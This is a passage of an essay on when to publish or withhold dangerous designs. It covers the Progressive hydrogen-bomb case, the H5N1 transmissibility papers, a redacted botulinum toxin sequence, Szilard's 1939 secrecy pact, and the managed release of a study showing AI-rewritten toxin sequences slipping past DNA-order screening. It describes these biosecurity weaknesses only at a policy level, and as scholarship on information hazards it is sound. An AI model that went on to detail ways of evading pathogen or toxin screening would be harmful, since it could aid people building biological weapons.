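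Morland had a degree in economics and no access to classified papers. By his own account (Morland, 2005), he began with a student's remark at a university seminar and the drawings in two encyclopaedias. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, gave him $500 for travel, and he took the ordinary visitors' tours of six of the seven factories that made parts for the bomb. He also showed drawings to physicists for comment. One, who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, mentioned something missing from a published drawing, and Morland suddenly saw how the pieces might fit together.

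Morland wanted the result in print partly because he was lecturing to environmental activists and wanted a model of the bomb that would make it look like a factory product instead of a mystery. He and his editors thought publication would do no harm. They also wanted a test case against the Atomic Energy Act, which treated all information about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted unless the government had released it, even if an outsider had worked it out from public sources. In the article, *The H-Bomb Secret* (1979), Morland wrote that his main reason was that secrecy gives a few designated "experts" the power to put subjects off limits. He conceded that the details might conceivably help India, Israel, Pakistan or South Africa.

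The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy in February 1979 to check the facts. Officials replied that parts were secret and offered to help rewrite them so the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued. Judge Robert Warren stopped publication the next day with a temporary order. On 26 March he proposed that five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, try to settle which passages to cut. The parties did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction. He knew of no earlier case in which an American court had restrained a publication in this way.

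Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement with the article's help, but thought it might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on wrong ideas. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had missed a simple point about chain reactions, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year. He also reasoned that wrongly letting the magazine publish might lead to nuclear war, while wrongly silencing it could be corrected later, and he called this difference the "disparity of risk".

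The government's case then weakened. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report on an open library shelf at Los Alamos, where the government had put it by mistake. According to The Progressive, officials eventually admitted that two of the three ideas they were trying to protect were already public, and said that Morland had got the third wrong. Chuck Hansen, who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own version of the design in a letter to a senator. The government went to court to stop a student newspaper in California from printing the letter, but *The Press Connection* in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September. The next day the government announced it would drop its case.

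The appeal court lifted the injunction on 28 September. Its entry of 1 October, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (United States Court of Appeals, Seventh Circuit, 1979), records the result as "dismissed". No higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right. The magazine published the article unaltered in November and a full page of Morland's corrections a month later.

### What citizens need to know

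Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told Warren that the country's security lay in open and informed debate about issues "which the people must decide". This reflects a familiar view of democracy, in which voters authorise and pay for a weapons policy that rests on technical claims. If only officials can examine those claims, voters must trust people with an interest in the answer.

The debate of 1949 and 1950 over whether to build the hydrogen bomb supports this view. Officials knew that American cities, many of them on the coasts, were more vulnerable to such a weapon than Soviet cities were. They also knew that building it would slow the production of atomic bombs when the country had few. Wellerstein recounts that they discussed the first point in private but mentioned neither in public.

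Warren replied to Knoll that he could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed construction details to hold this debate. The history supports him surprisingly well. The facts officials hid in 1950 were about what the bomb would do and what it would cost, and a voter could have weighed them without knowing how it worked. Morland himself did not rely much on the details being useful, though he thought they might prove essential.

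Knoll and his colleagues replied that officials cannot be trusted to separate technical details from matters of policy. The order that silenced government scientists in 1950 was supposed to cover only technical information, but nobody could say what counted as technical. By September 1979 the government's lawyers argued that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect technical information. The editors pointed out that this would let the government suppress the details of the next nuclear power accident. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had begun two days after Warren's injunction.

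Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, gave a better reply in private letters to the physicist Hans Bethe, whose affidavit had supported the injunction. Morland published the exchange in 2002 as *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder thought the principle was no longer a secret, and that pretending otherwise gave people a false sense of security. He argued that if they understood that the real obstacle to building nuclear weapons was getting the material, they would put more effort into controlling it.

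Bethe did not think this justified printing the article. He worried that scientists in countries such as South Africa and Argentina might not find the main idea by themselves, and he did not want to serve it to them "on a platter". He agreed that a country would still face many other obstacles, but wanted to keep secrecy as a first line of defence. In a final handwritten note he conceded that Kidder was right about two of the published sources. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had already been out. Bethe may have meant less than that, as the note is only a few lines long.

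Kidder's point about false security is convincing, but making it did not require publishing the whole design. A group of physicists with security clearance could have read the article and told the public that an outsider had worked out the principle. Morland would presumably have objected that citizens would then be trusting experts again. But they had to trust experts anyway, since few readers of *The Progressive* could have spotted the errors he later corrected.

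The effect on public debate seems to have been small. Reporters at Morland's press conference were bored, and many of his allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought he had been rash. Wellerstein cites a former official of the American arms control agency who argued that the article increased neither public scrutiny of nuclear weapons nor pressure for arms control. Morland, however, says that the corrected diagram let him show which company made which part, and that within a few years activists had driven all those contractors out of the business.

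The harm also seems to have been small. Wellerstein found that no further country developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. The article may still have sped up a programme that some government never finished, but this record fits Morland's view that the main barrier was industrial capacity, not knowledge.

### Distrust of the keepers

Supporters of scientific freedom have another reason for publishing, which would apply even if voters never read a technical article. Scientists correct one another's mistakes, and they cannot correct work they have not seen. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton counted the sharing of results among the basic norms of science and treated secrecy as the opposite of that norm. In 1950 the physicist Niels Bohr called for an "open world" in an open letter to the United Nations, because he thought that states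 that hid their science from one another could never build enough trust to control nuclear weapons. Sissela Bok argued in *Secrets* (1982) that control over secret information is a form of power, and that people who escape criticism tend to show worse judgment and behave worse.

Like Leonardo's, this argument starts from distrust, but it distrusts the keepers of the design. A sole keeper of a powerful design can do things that others can neither match nor prepare for, and can choose the critics by deciding who may see it. John Buell, an editor at *The Progressive*, applied this argument to the hydrogen bomb in the issue that carried Morland's article. He cited York's estimate that fewer than a hundred scientists and political leaders had decided to build it. No advocate of arms control took part in the official debate, because none had the necessary clearance. Buell also described a 1953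 test in Nevada that exposed children in Utah to radioactive iodine, after which government scientists withheld the facts and ridiculed local people's fears. His essay is a polemic, and its claim that secrecy served American business is much harder to establish than these abuses. The dispute over open AI weights, on which the industry published a letter in July 2026, involves the same worry about who holds the power.

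This argument works poorly for weapons because publishing a design does not share out the power equally. Ordinary citizens cannot build a hydrogen bomb, so publication gives them no protection from a government that has one. It mainly helps other governments, and a person who distrusts the first keeper may have no better reason to trust the next. One state's power to destroy a city also does not cancel another's, as one vote can cancel another. Courts, legislators and inspectors could restrain the keeper without publishing the design.

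The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that new nuclear states would behave cautiously because any attack would invite retaliation, so a gradual spread might make war less likely. If he was right, distributing such power more widely would not be a disaster. But his argument requires that others can identify and deter every new owner, and an author who publishes a design cannot restrict its readers to people who meet that condition.

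The other reply is that keepers can ignore overseers who work in secret. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, whose members all had clearance, thought much of the information needed to judge the hydrogen bomb should be public. Its deliberations stayed secret, and President Truman approved the bomb. This is a serious objection to closed oversight, but the committee wanted to release information needed for a decision, which is much less than a design.

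Whether distrust of the keepers favours publishing also depends on whether they already have the design. Wiener distrusted the American armed forces as much as Buell did, yet he planned not to publish his future work, because publication would have given the forces something they did not yet have. But they had already had the hydrogen bomb since the 1950s, so a magazine could not have strengthened them by describing it.

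### Which designs the arguments cover

The argument against shielding careless makers applies to locks, ciphers and other defences, and to methods of breaking them, as long as the people at risk can repair the weakness or protect themselves in some other way. It does not apply to weapons whose victims could do nothing useful with the design. Democratic oversight justifies publishing what a weapon does, what it costs and whom it endangers. It justifies publishing the full design only if people dispute whether the weapon works or is safe, for instance whether a warhead might explode in a plane crash, and independent experts have no other way to check.

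Fear of concentrated power is a good reason to publish designs that weaker people can use to protect themselves from whoever would otherwise keep those designs secret. A strong cipher is the clearest example, since a dissident can use it as well as a ministry can. A hydrogen bomb is close to the opposite, because, as Morland wrote, building one takes the resources of at least a medium-sized government.

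## The case for releasing only part: edited papers, delay and vetted access

Biologists often produce data that may help one laboratory prepare a vaccine against a virus and help another make that virus more dangerous. Publishing all the data helps both laboratories, while withholding it deprives the vaccine makers of information they could use.

Supporters of partial release think an author can often avoid choosing between full publication and withholding, because readers need different amounts of detail. A health minister deciding how much vaccine to store needs to know that a bird virus could start spreading between people. A few laboratories need to know which changes in the virus to watch for. Hardly anyone needs the whole method. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that authors should disclose dangerous information in whatever way most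 disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. That is possible only if the useful part is still useful without the dangerous part, or if someone can tell good readers from bad ones.

### Four ways to release part of a design

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that authors can vary what they share, with whom and when. Redaction limits what they share. They publish the finding but cut the methods section, a gene sequence or some other detail that a reader would need to reproduce it. On its own, redaction keeps that detail from everyone, including people who could build a defence. It does not fully protect the detail if reviewers or a conference audience have already seen it, or if a skilled reader can work it out. Redaction also has scientific drawbacks. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) lists the usual complaints: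 nobody can repeat the work, readers cannot check the conclusions, and data that look useless today may matter later.

Delay keeps the detail from the public until a defence exists, such as a drug or a software repair. Whoever builds the defence usually needs the detail, so delay seldom works without some private sharing. An attacker who makes the same discovery during the wait could use it before the defence is ready. The author also has to decide what to do if the defence never arrives.

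Staged release, the step-by-step method OpenAI used for GPT-2, works for harms like spam, which are frequent, small and easy to see, and so show up between steps. It works poorly for pathogens because the first sign of misuse might be an epidemic.

Managed access can fail through the vetted people it admits. An approved reader can copy a file, lose a laptop or turn out to be dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans. He died before any trial, but if the FBI was right, the sender would have passed almost any check.

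### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but it killed 454 of the 860 people confirmed to have caught it from 2003 to early 2018, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Lewis and colleagues. The virus had not evolved to spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two laboratories reported that altered versions could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. Fouchier announced his result at a conference before any security board had seen his paper. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

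The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the American government, reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. Its members thought the public should learn the main finding, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But they also thought the details would let other people make such a virus, so they recommended publishing the conclusions without them. *Science* and *Nature*, which had the papers, said they would agree only if someone set up a way to give the details to health officials and others who needed them.

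In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting attended almost entirely by influenza researchers recommended publishing both H5N1 papers in full. When the US biosecurity advisory board met again at the end of March, its members learned that redaction would trigger export controls and that selective sharing was not feasible, according to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015). American export rules exempt openly published research, but sending a redacted part of a paper to a foreign colleague can require a licence, and many of the people monitoring H5N1 were abroad. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy since 1985 had also recognised only two options, open publication and classification. Classification was impractical because both teams had worked in unclassified laboratories.

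The board now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the mutations in the revised papers did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They had also seen unpublished evidence that knowing the mutations might help people track the virus in the wild, and they feared American redaction would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus in the near term. They doubted the benefit because existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and natural viruses might evolve along a different path. Both papers were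 published in full, in May and June 2012.

This reversal is poor evidence that redaction does not work, since nobody tried it, though people often cite it as a defeat for redaction. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributed the change to a better understanding of the work's benefits to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote that the advice about export controls effectively forced a yes-or-no decision. Both explanations may be right. In its report, the board treated the lack of a way to share sensitive results as an urgent problem but did not give it as a reason for the vote.

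The majority also did not accept that a complete recipe should be public. They advised leaving out any additional information that would let a reader build a virus both highly lethal and airborne in mammals. The twelve in the majority and the six in the minority disagreed largely about whether Fouchier's paper already contained such information.

### A botulinum toxin without its gene sequence

The next year another group of scientists did what the board had first proposed. The California Department of Public Health had investigated a case of botulism in a baby and found what looked like the first new type of botulinum toxin in about forty years. None of the available antitoxins seemed to stop it. The researchers themselves suggested leaving out the gene sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database. CIDRAP's *Scientists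 find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported in October 2013 that the plan was to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

Fouchier asked why the team had not waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything. The journal's deputy editor told Branswell, a health reporter, that other scientists needed to know. Doctors treating a patient with an unfamiliar form of botulism would presumably have wanted to know too.

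It was unclear who had approved the decision. The journal's editors wrote that the authors had consulted several government agencies and "received approval". In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) replied for the US health department that officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

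Other scientists soon questioned whether the toxin was a new type, including Johnson (2014) in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*. Government scientists published the sequence in December 2014, about fourteen months after the first papers. They already knew of preliminary work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suggesting that an existing antitoxin worked. The full results, published in June 2015, showed that a licensed antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice and in cell cultures, and that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. The lead CDC researcher guessed that the Californians had used an older and weaker antitoxin.

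The alarm had some basis. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2016), by the original team and their collaborators, reported that existing antitoxins neutralised the toxin only in very large amounts, and argued for better ones. But the redaction probably delayed the correction. Lewis and colleagues think it reduced the number of groups able to work on a treatment. They judge that the worst plausible outcome was a terrorist weapon, not a global catastrophe, so limited disclosure might have been safer.

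Paul Keim, a former chairman of the NSABB, had signed the 2013 editorial by Casadevall and colleagues that praised the journal. In 2015 he still thought it had been right to publish a warning and leave out the sequence. But he objected, CIDRAP reported, that the Californians had given the sequence to nobody. Vetted laboratories received the bacterium, which allowed the CDC to test the claim, but they had to sequence it again themselves. Keim thought they should have received the bacterium sooner and been given the sequence in confidence. Sharing the bacterium with vetted laboratories allowed other scientists to find the mistake, but withholding the sequence slowed their work.

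### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

In 2013, Casadevall and colleagues asked who counts as a responsible scientist, who may see the data, who will preserve it, and when the secrecy ends. A decade later, a team led from Microsoft had to answer these questions.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. AI protein-design tools can now rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, although it may still fold into much the same shape. While preparing for a workshop in October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used such tools to rewrite the toxin ricin on a computer. According to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, they sent the results to four DNA companies, and nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening. At the workshop, the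 National Security Council official in charge of biosecurity advised them not to distribute their paper.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported that existing screening software could not reliably detect sequences rewritten with these tools, and thousands got through. They treated the weakness as computer security researchers treat an unpatched flaw. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, makers of screening software and government officials to design and distribute a repair, and they published only after the industry had widely adopted it. The repaired software caught far more of the rewritten sequences, especially those most likely to work like the original protein.

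The study tested only software, and nobody made the rewritten proteins, so it could not show how many would have been poisonous. Later evidence is fairly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the repaired software still worked if a customer ordered a sequence in short pieces. Two of the four programs did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on the old ones. They also cite a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software. But they warn that this kind of screening will fail if AI tools become able to design working proteins that barely resemble any known one.

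Before publishing, the Microsoft team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to reveal. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce the work, and some wanted very little. The team settled on managed access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how it works:

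1. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard. Low-risk summaries are at the bottom, sensitive technical data come next, and the most important software is at the top.
2. A researcher who wants restricted material gives a name, an affiliation and an intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
4. An approved researcher signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to pass it on.

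IBBIS can release material when the danger has passed. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work. The 2026 study uses the same arrangement for its data.

These rules answer most of the questions from 2013, and *Science* accepted them. But Microsoft's account omits how many requests the committee has approved or refused, so it is hard to judge how well the vetting works. The delay also had favourable conditions, because a fairly small number of companies had to install the repair and they could do it by changing software. The California team needed a drug, and no comparable repair would have protected the public from an airborne H5N1.

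### Giving away the news that it can be done

Critics of partial release object that news of a success may be the most valuable information an author has. A rival who knows that a problem has a solution will keep working on it without worrying that the effort is hopeless. News can also create interest in a weapon where there was none. Lewis and colleagues report that American alarm about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

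The objection is strong in the H5N1 case. The NSABB noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, so a trained virologist who heard that they had succeeded would have known roughly where to begin. Redaction would mainly have hindered people with less skill. Anyone who followed the long public argument over the missing details could then infer that the experiment was worth copying.

One reply is that news of the result also serves as a warning. If the two teams had said nothing, governments would have remained unsure whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and might have spent less on vaccines and surveillance. But the value of a warning depends on whether anyone can do something useful in response.

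The protein team responded better by keeping quiet about the weakness until the repair was in place. That requires someone to notice the danger early. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to predict, before starting, which projects might produce dangerous information, because trying to impose secrecy at the end tends to draw attention to that information. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) recommends that institutions and journals also review risky manuscripts before submission, using agreed criteria for redacting or delaying details. Such a review could have caught the botulinum sequence, but it would have come too late for Fouchier's conference talk.

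### Reconstructing the missing part

A determined reader may be able to restore what an author has cut. David Relman, a member of the NSABB, defended the botulinum redaction in 2013 even though he expected the data to get out eventually. He thought the purpose of withholding them was to allow time for a defence.

Reconstruction is also harder for some people than for others. The laboratories that resequenced the botulinum gene could do so because they had received the bacterium under federal rules, and a criminal without the bacterium could not have done the same. Redaction works against people who could follow written instructions but could not work out the method themselves. An author should therefore remove whatever would be hardest to rediscover. This may be a practical trick that the author hardly thinks of as secret, since, as Lewis and colleagues note, it need not be an experimental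 result.

The objection also applies to AI models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and it predicted poorly on human viruses. Other researchers later trained it further on sequences from human viruses, and its predictions improved. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with that later work, cites both results as evidence that data on human viruses are important for giving models dangerous abilities. If so, leaving the data out of one model achieves little while anyone can download them and train the model on them.

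They therefore propose to control the most dangerous new data before AI developers can get them. Their scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with stricter restrictions than the last. Level 0 holds the vast majority of biological data, which would stay open. Level 1 covers general data on the viruses that Evo 2's developers left out, and level 2 covers traits such as which species a virus can infect. Level 3 covers how viruses spread among people, cause disease and resist treatment. Level 4 covers variants that are more dangerous than the natural virus.

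The scheme would leave most data that are already public unrestricted, which is sensible because nobody could recall them. It also assumes that the greatest danger will come from laboratory measurements of what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this but admit they may be wrong. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its sequence alone. If future models can learn the dangerous traits from ordinary sequences, the scheme's upper levels would restrict the wrong data.

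### People without an institution

Vetting tends to favour people with a university or company behind them. IBBIS, for example, asks for an affiliation. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier system for biological AI tools, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, in which research institutions vouch for their own scientists. They think such checks are needed because filters on a model's answers cannot reliably predict what a new protein will do. But an independent researcher has nobody to vouch for them, and a committee may not recognise a small laboratory in a poor country, even if it is in a region where the disease is common.

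Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein designers, credits open sharing of code and trained models with bringing protein design tools to researchers in many more fields, including people without specialised computing skills. Under vetted access, even a successful application takes time. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, the form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its AI platform, says a review may take up to 30 days. That delay might reasonably lead a student with a two-month project to choose another topic.

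Managed access admits more people than secrecy does, and an outsider whom IBBIS turns away is no worse off than if Microsoft had kept the data to itself. But that outsider would have had the data under full publication, and the best way to limit such losses is to restrict very little. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) makes this argument for protein-design software, whose uses include vaccines and hardier crops. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching the checks to the danger of the tool and the kind of access a user wants, and weighing security against fair access for legitimate researchers. Under such a scheme, someone who wants to run a low-risk tool on a website should face few questions, while someone who wants a copy of a dangerous one would face many.

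Another approach requires less trust in the user. In what Bloomfield and colleagues call a trusted research environment, scientists send their programs to the data instead of receiving a copy, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England does this with health records. Because users never hold the data, the operator could perhaps admit people with weaker credentials, although Bloomfield and colleagues still want rigorous identity checks. They acknowledge that existing systems of this kind have not handled large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters. They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. In an outbreak, the scientist closest to the first patients may work at a hospital unknown to any vetting committee.

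## Would the likely users get the design anyway?

Redaction, delay and vetting all burden honest readers, and they add no safety if the likely users would soon have had the design without the author's help. Wiener partly conceded this when he told the missile builder where else to ask for his paper. Authors who want to publish often argue that the design will get out anyway. They are sometimes right, but that depends on what strangers can do, which an author may know little about.

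Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for having the design without the author's help. They describe three ways attackers may get it: discovering it independently, learning it from one another, or reading it in another researcher's publication.

Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a design but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A group with world-class scientists hardly needs the paper, and a group that cannot understand it gains nothing. Who falls in the zone depends on what the author releases. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had will help even very strong groups. A ready-made program for exploiting a software flaw helps people with almost no skill, and the weights of an AI model help those who could not afford to train one.

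Judging only by the strongest rival is therefore a mistake. After the Second World War, former members of the Manhattan Project, which had built the American atomic bomb, argued that there was "no secret to be kept". According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they thought Soviet scientists were just as able to discover the physics. They were roughly right about the Soviet Union. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Soviet physicists had no useful intelligence on how to design a hydrogen bomb. Yet in November 1955, three years after the first American test, they tested one with features similar to the American design. But the Soviet success is weak evidence about countries with fewer physicists, which were the ones that worried Judge Warren and Hans Bethe when they considered Morland's article.

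### How long a secret lasts

A simple model can help estimate how much delay withholding a design can achieve. If *n* groups search independently for the same design, and each finds it at a steady rate of *r* per year, then in a short time Δ*t* each group succeeds with probability of about *r*Δ*t*. The chance that any of them succeeds in that time is about *nr*Δ*t*, the same as for a single group working *n* times as fast. The chance that nobody has succeeded after *t* years is e^(−*nrt*), and the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(*nr*) years.

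At *r* = 0.25, one group takes four years on average to get the design. With eight groups, the average time until the first one gets it falls to six months, and there is an 86% chance that at least one has it within a year. An author who considers only one hostile group will overestimate how long the design will stay secret.

But the first discovery may not cause most of the harm. If the eight groups are rivals who keep secrets from one another, seven still lack the design when the first one finds it. The table compares the two cases with publication, assuming every group could use the design as soon as it had it.

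| Eight groups, *r* = 0.25 | Author publishes | Author withholds, groups share at once | Author withholds, groups never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait until some group has the design | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Average wait until a given group has it | None | 6 months | 4 years |
| Average number of groups with it after one year | 8 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Average number of groups with it after four years | 8 | 8 | 5.1 |

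So withholding a design can do a lot of good even when the author is quite sure that somebody will find it soon, as long as the finder is likely to keep it private. Criminals who sell their methods online are closer to the middle column, and hostile states are usually closer to the last column.

The model is crude. Real groups read the same journals and buy the same equipment, so they tend to get close to a discovery together. In 2017, for example, teams at Google, the German firm Cyberus Technology and Graz University of Technology independently discovered Meltdown, a security flaw in processors that Intel had been selling for many years. The rate may also rise with time, as it does for AI developers who publish their weights and trail the leading closed models by only months. If a group could never make the discovery, its *r* is zero and it has to wait for someone else to share or publish.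 In practice, the hardest part for an author is guessing both numbers.

### Szilard asks physicists to keep quiet

Two groups of physicists guessed badly in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which one atomic nucleus releases particles that act on others. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), recounts that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

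In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that scientists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong team in Paris. Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe the letter as a clear request not to publish if neutrons appeared. In Weart's account, Szilard wrote more vaguely that steps against publication might be necessary and that he would cable if anyone agreed on them. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

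Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues found the same thing at about the same time. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Then Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

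Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team could hardly imagine everyone keeping to such an unusual agreement when, as far as they knew, only two refugees were behind it. If others published first, the French might not get the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and they thought an American press release had already given the news away, though it had actually described a harmless side effect. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of how many neutrons each split released. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was really possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments. Weart thinks it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

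Joliot's team and Fermi both believed that physicists everywhere were working hard on the question, but Weart found that only their two groups were doing this kind of experiment. Fermi's group was willing to wait before publishing. Silence from Paris might not have delayed the result for long, since other good laboratories could presumably have caught up within months. It would also have held back Britain, whose later report that a bomb was feasible encouraged the Americans to build one. Even so, by publishing, the French gave up a better chance of delay than they thought they had.

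Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In February 1940 he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and that spring he persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis already in proof. Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for bombs, and Szilard talked him into delaying it. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted, without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

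By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun writing to journal editors to propose a voluntary scheme. Editors would send papers on fission to his committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

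### The carbon measurement

The results that American physicists withheld in 1940 included Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbed very few neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the measurement, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to.

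In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher neutron absorption in graphite than the Americans had, and concluded that it would not work as a moderator. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might have led the Germans to take a different approach and "conceivably" changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, still treats Bothe's result as an error. If so, withholding the American figure did enormous good.

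Park, Herzele and Koeth translated the German reports and dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated Bothe's result and found that he had overestimated the absorption by about a fifth, because he used the same wrong value for another property of carbon as Fermi did. But Bothe's graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, did contain too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. His colleague Wilhelm Hanle reported the boron within months. The army acknowledged the impurity in a February 1942 review and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Graphite is made from coke, and steelmakers needed all the coke they could get. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave the work the highest wartime priority.

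Werner Heisenberg had estimated carbon's absorption from theory in 1939 and got the same value that Fermi and Anderson obtained in April 1940. Their paper would only have confirmed what the Germans already had. It might have led Bothe to suspect his graphite sooner, but he would still have had no better graphite to use. Park and colleagues make a strong case, so withholding the figure probably changed little. Szilard's request was still a reasonable precaution, because he could not have known about German coke supplies.

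### A silence noticed in Moscow

Soviet physicists learned from what their Western colleagues published. They turned their attention to the American and German work after a 1940 *New York Times* article, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). That same year Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, although he had wondered whether he should. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the method in 1941 to calculate that a bomb might need only kilograms of uranium, not tons, and they stressed how much the paper had helped them. They were skilled enough to use the method but had not yet devised it themselves, although as strong theorists they might have worked it out later.

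Likely users can also learn from the absence of publications. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start one.

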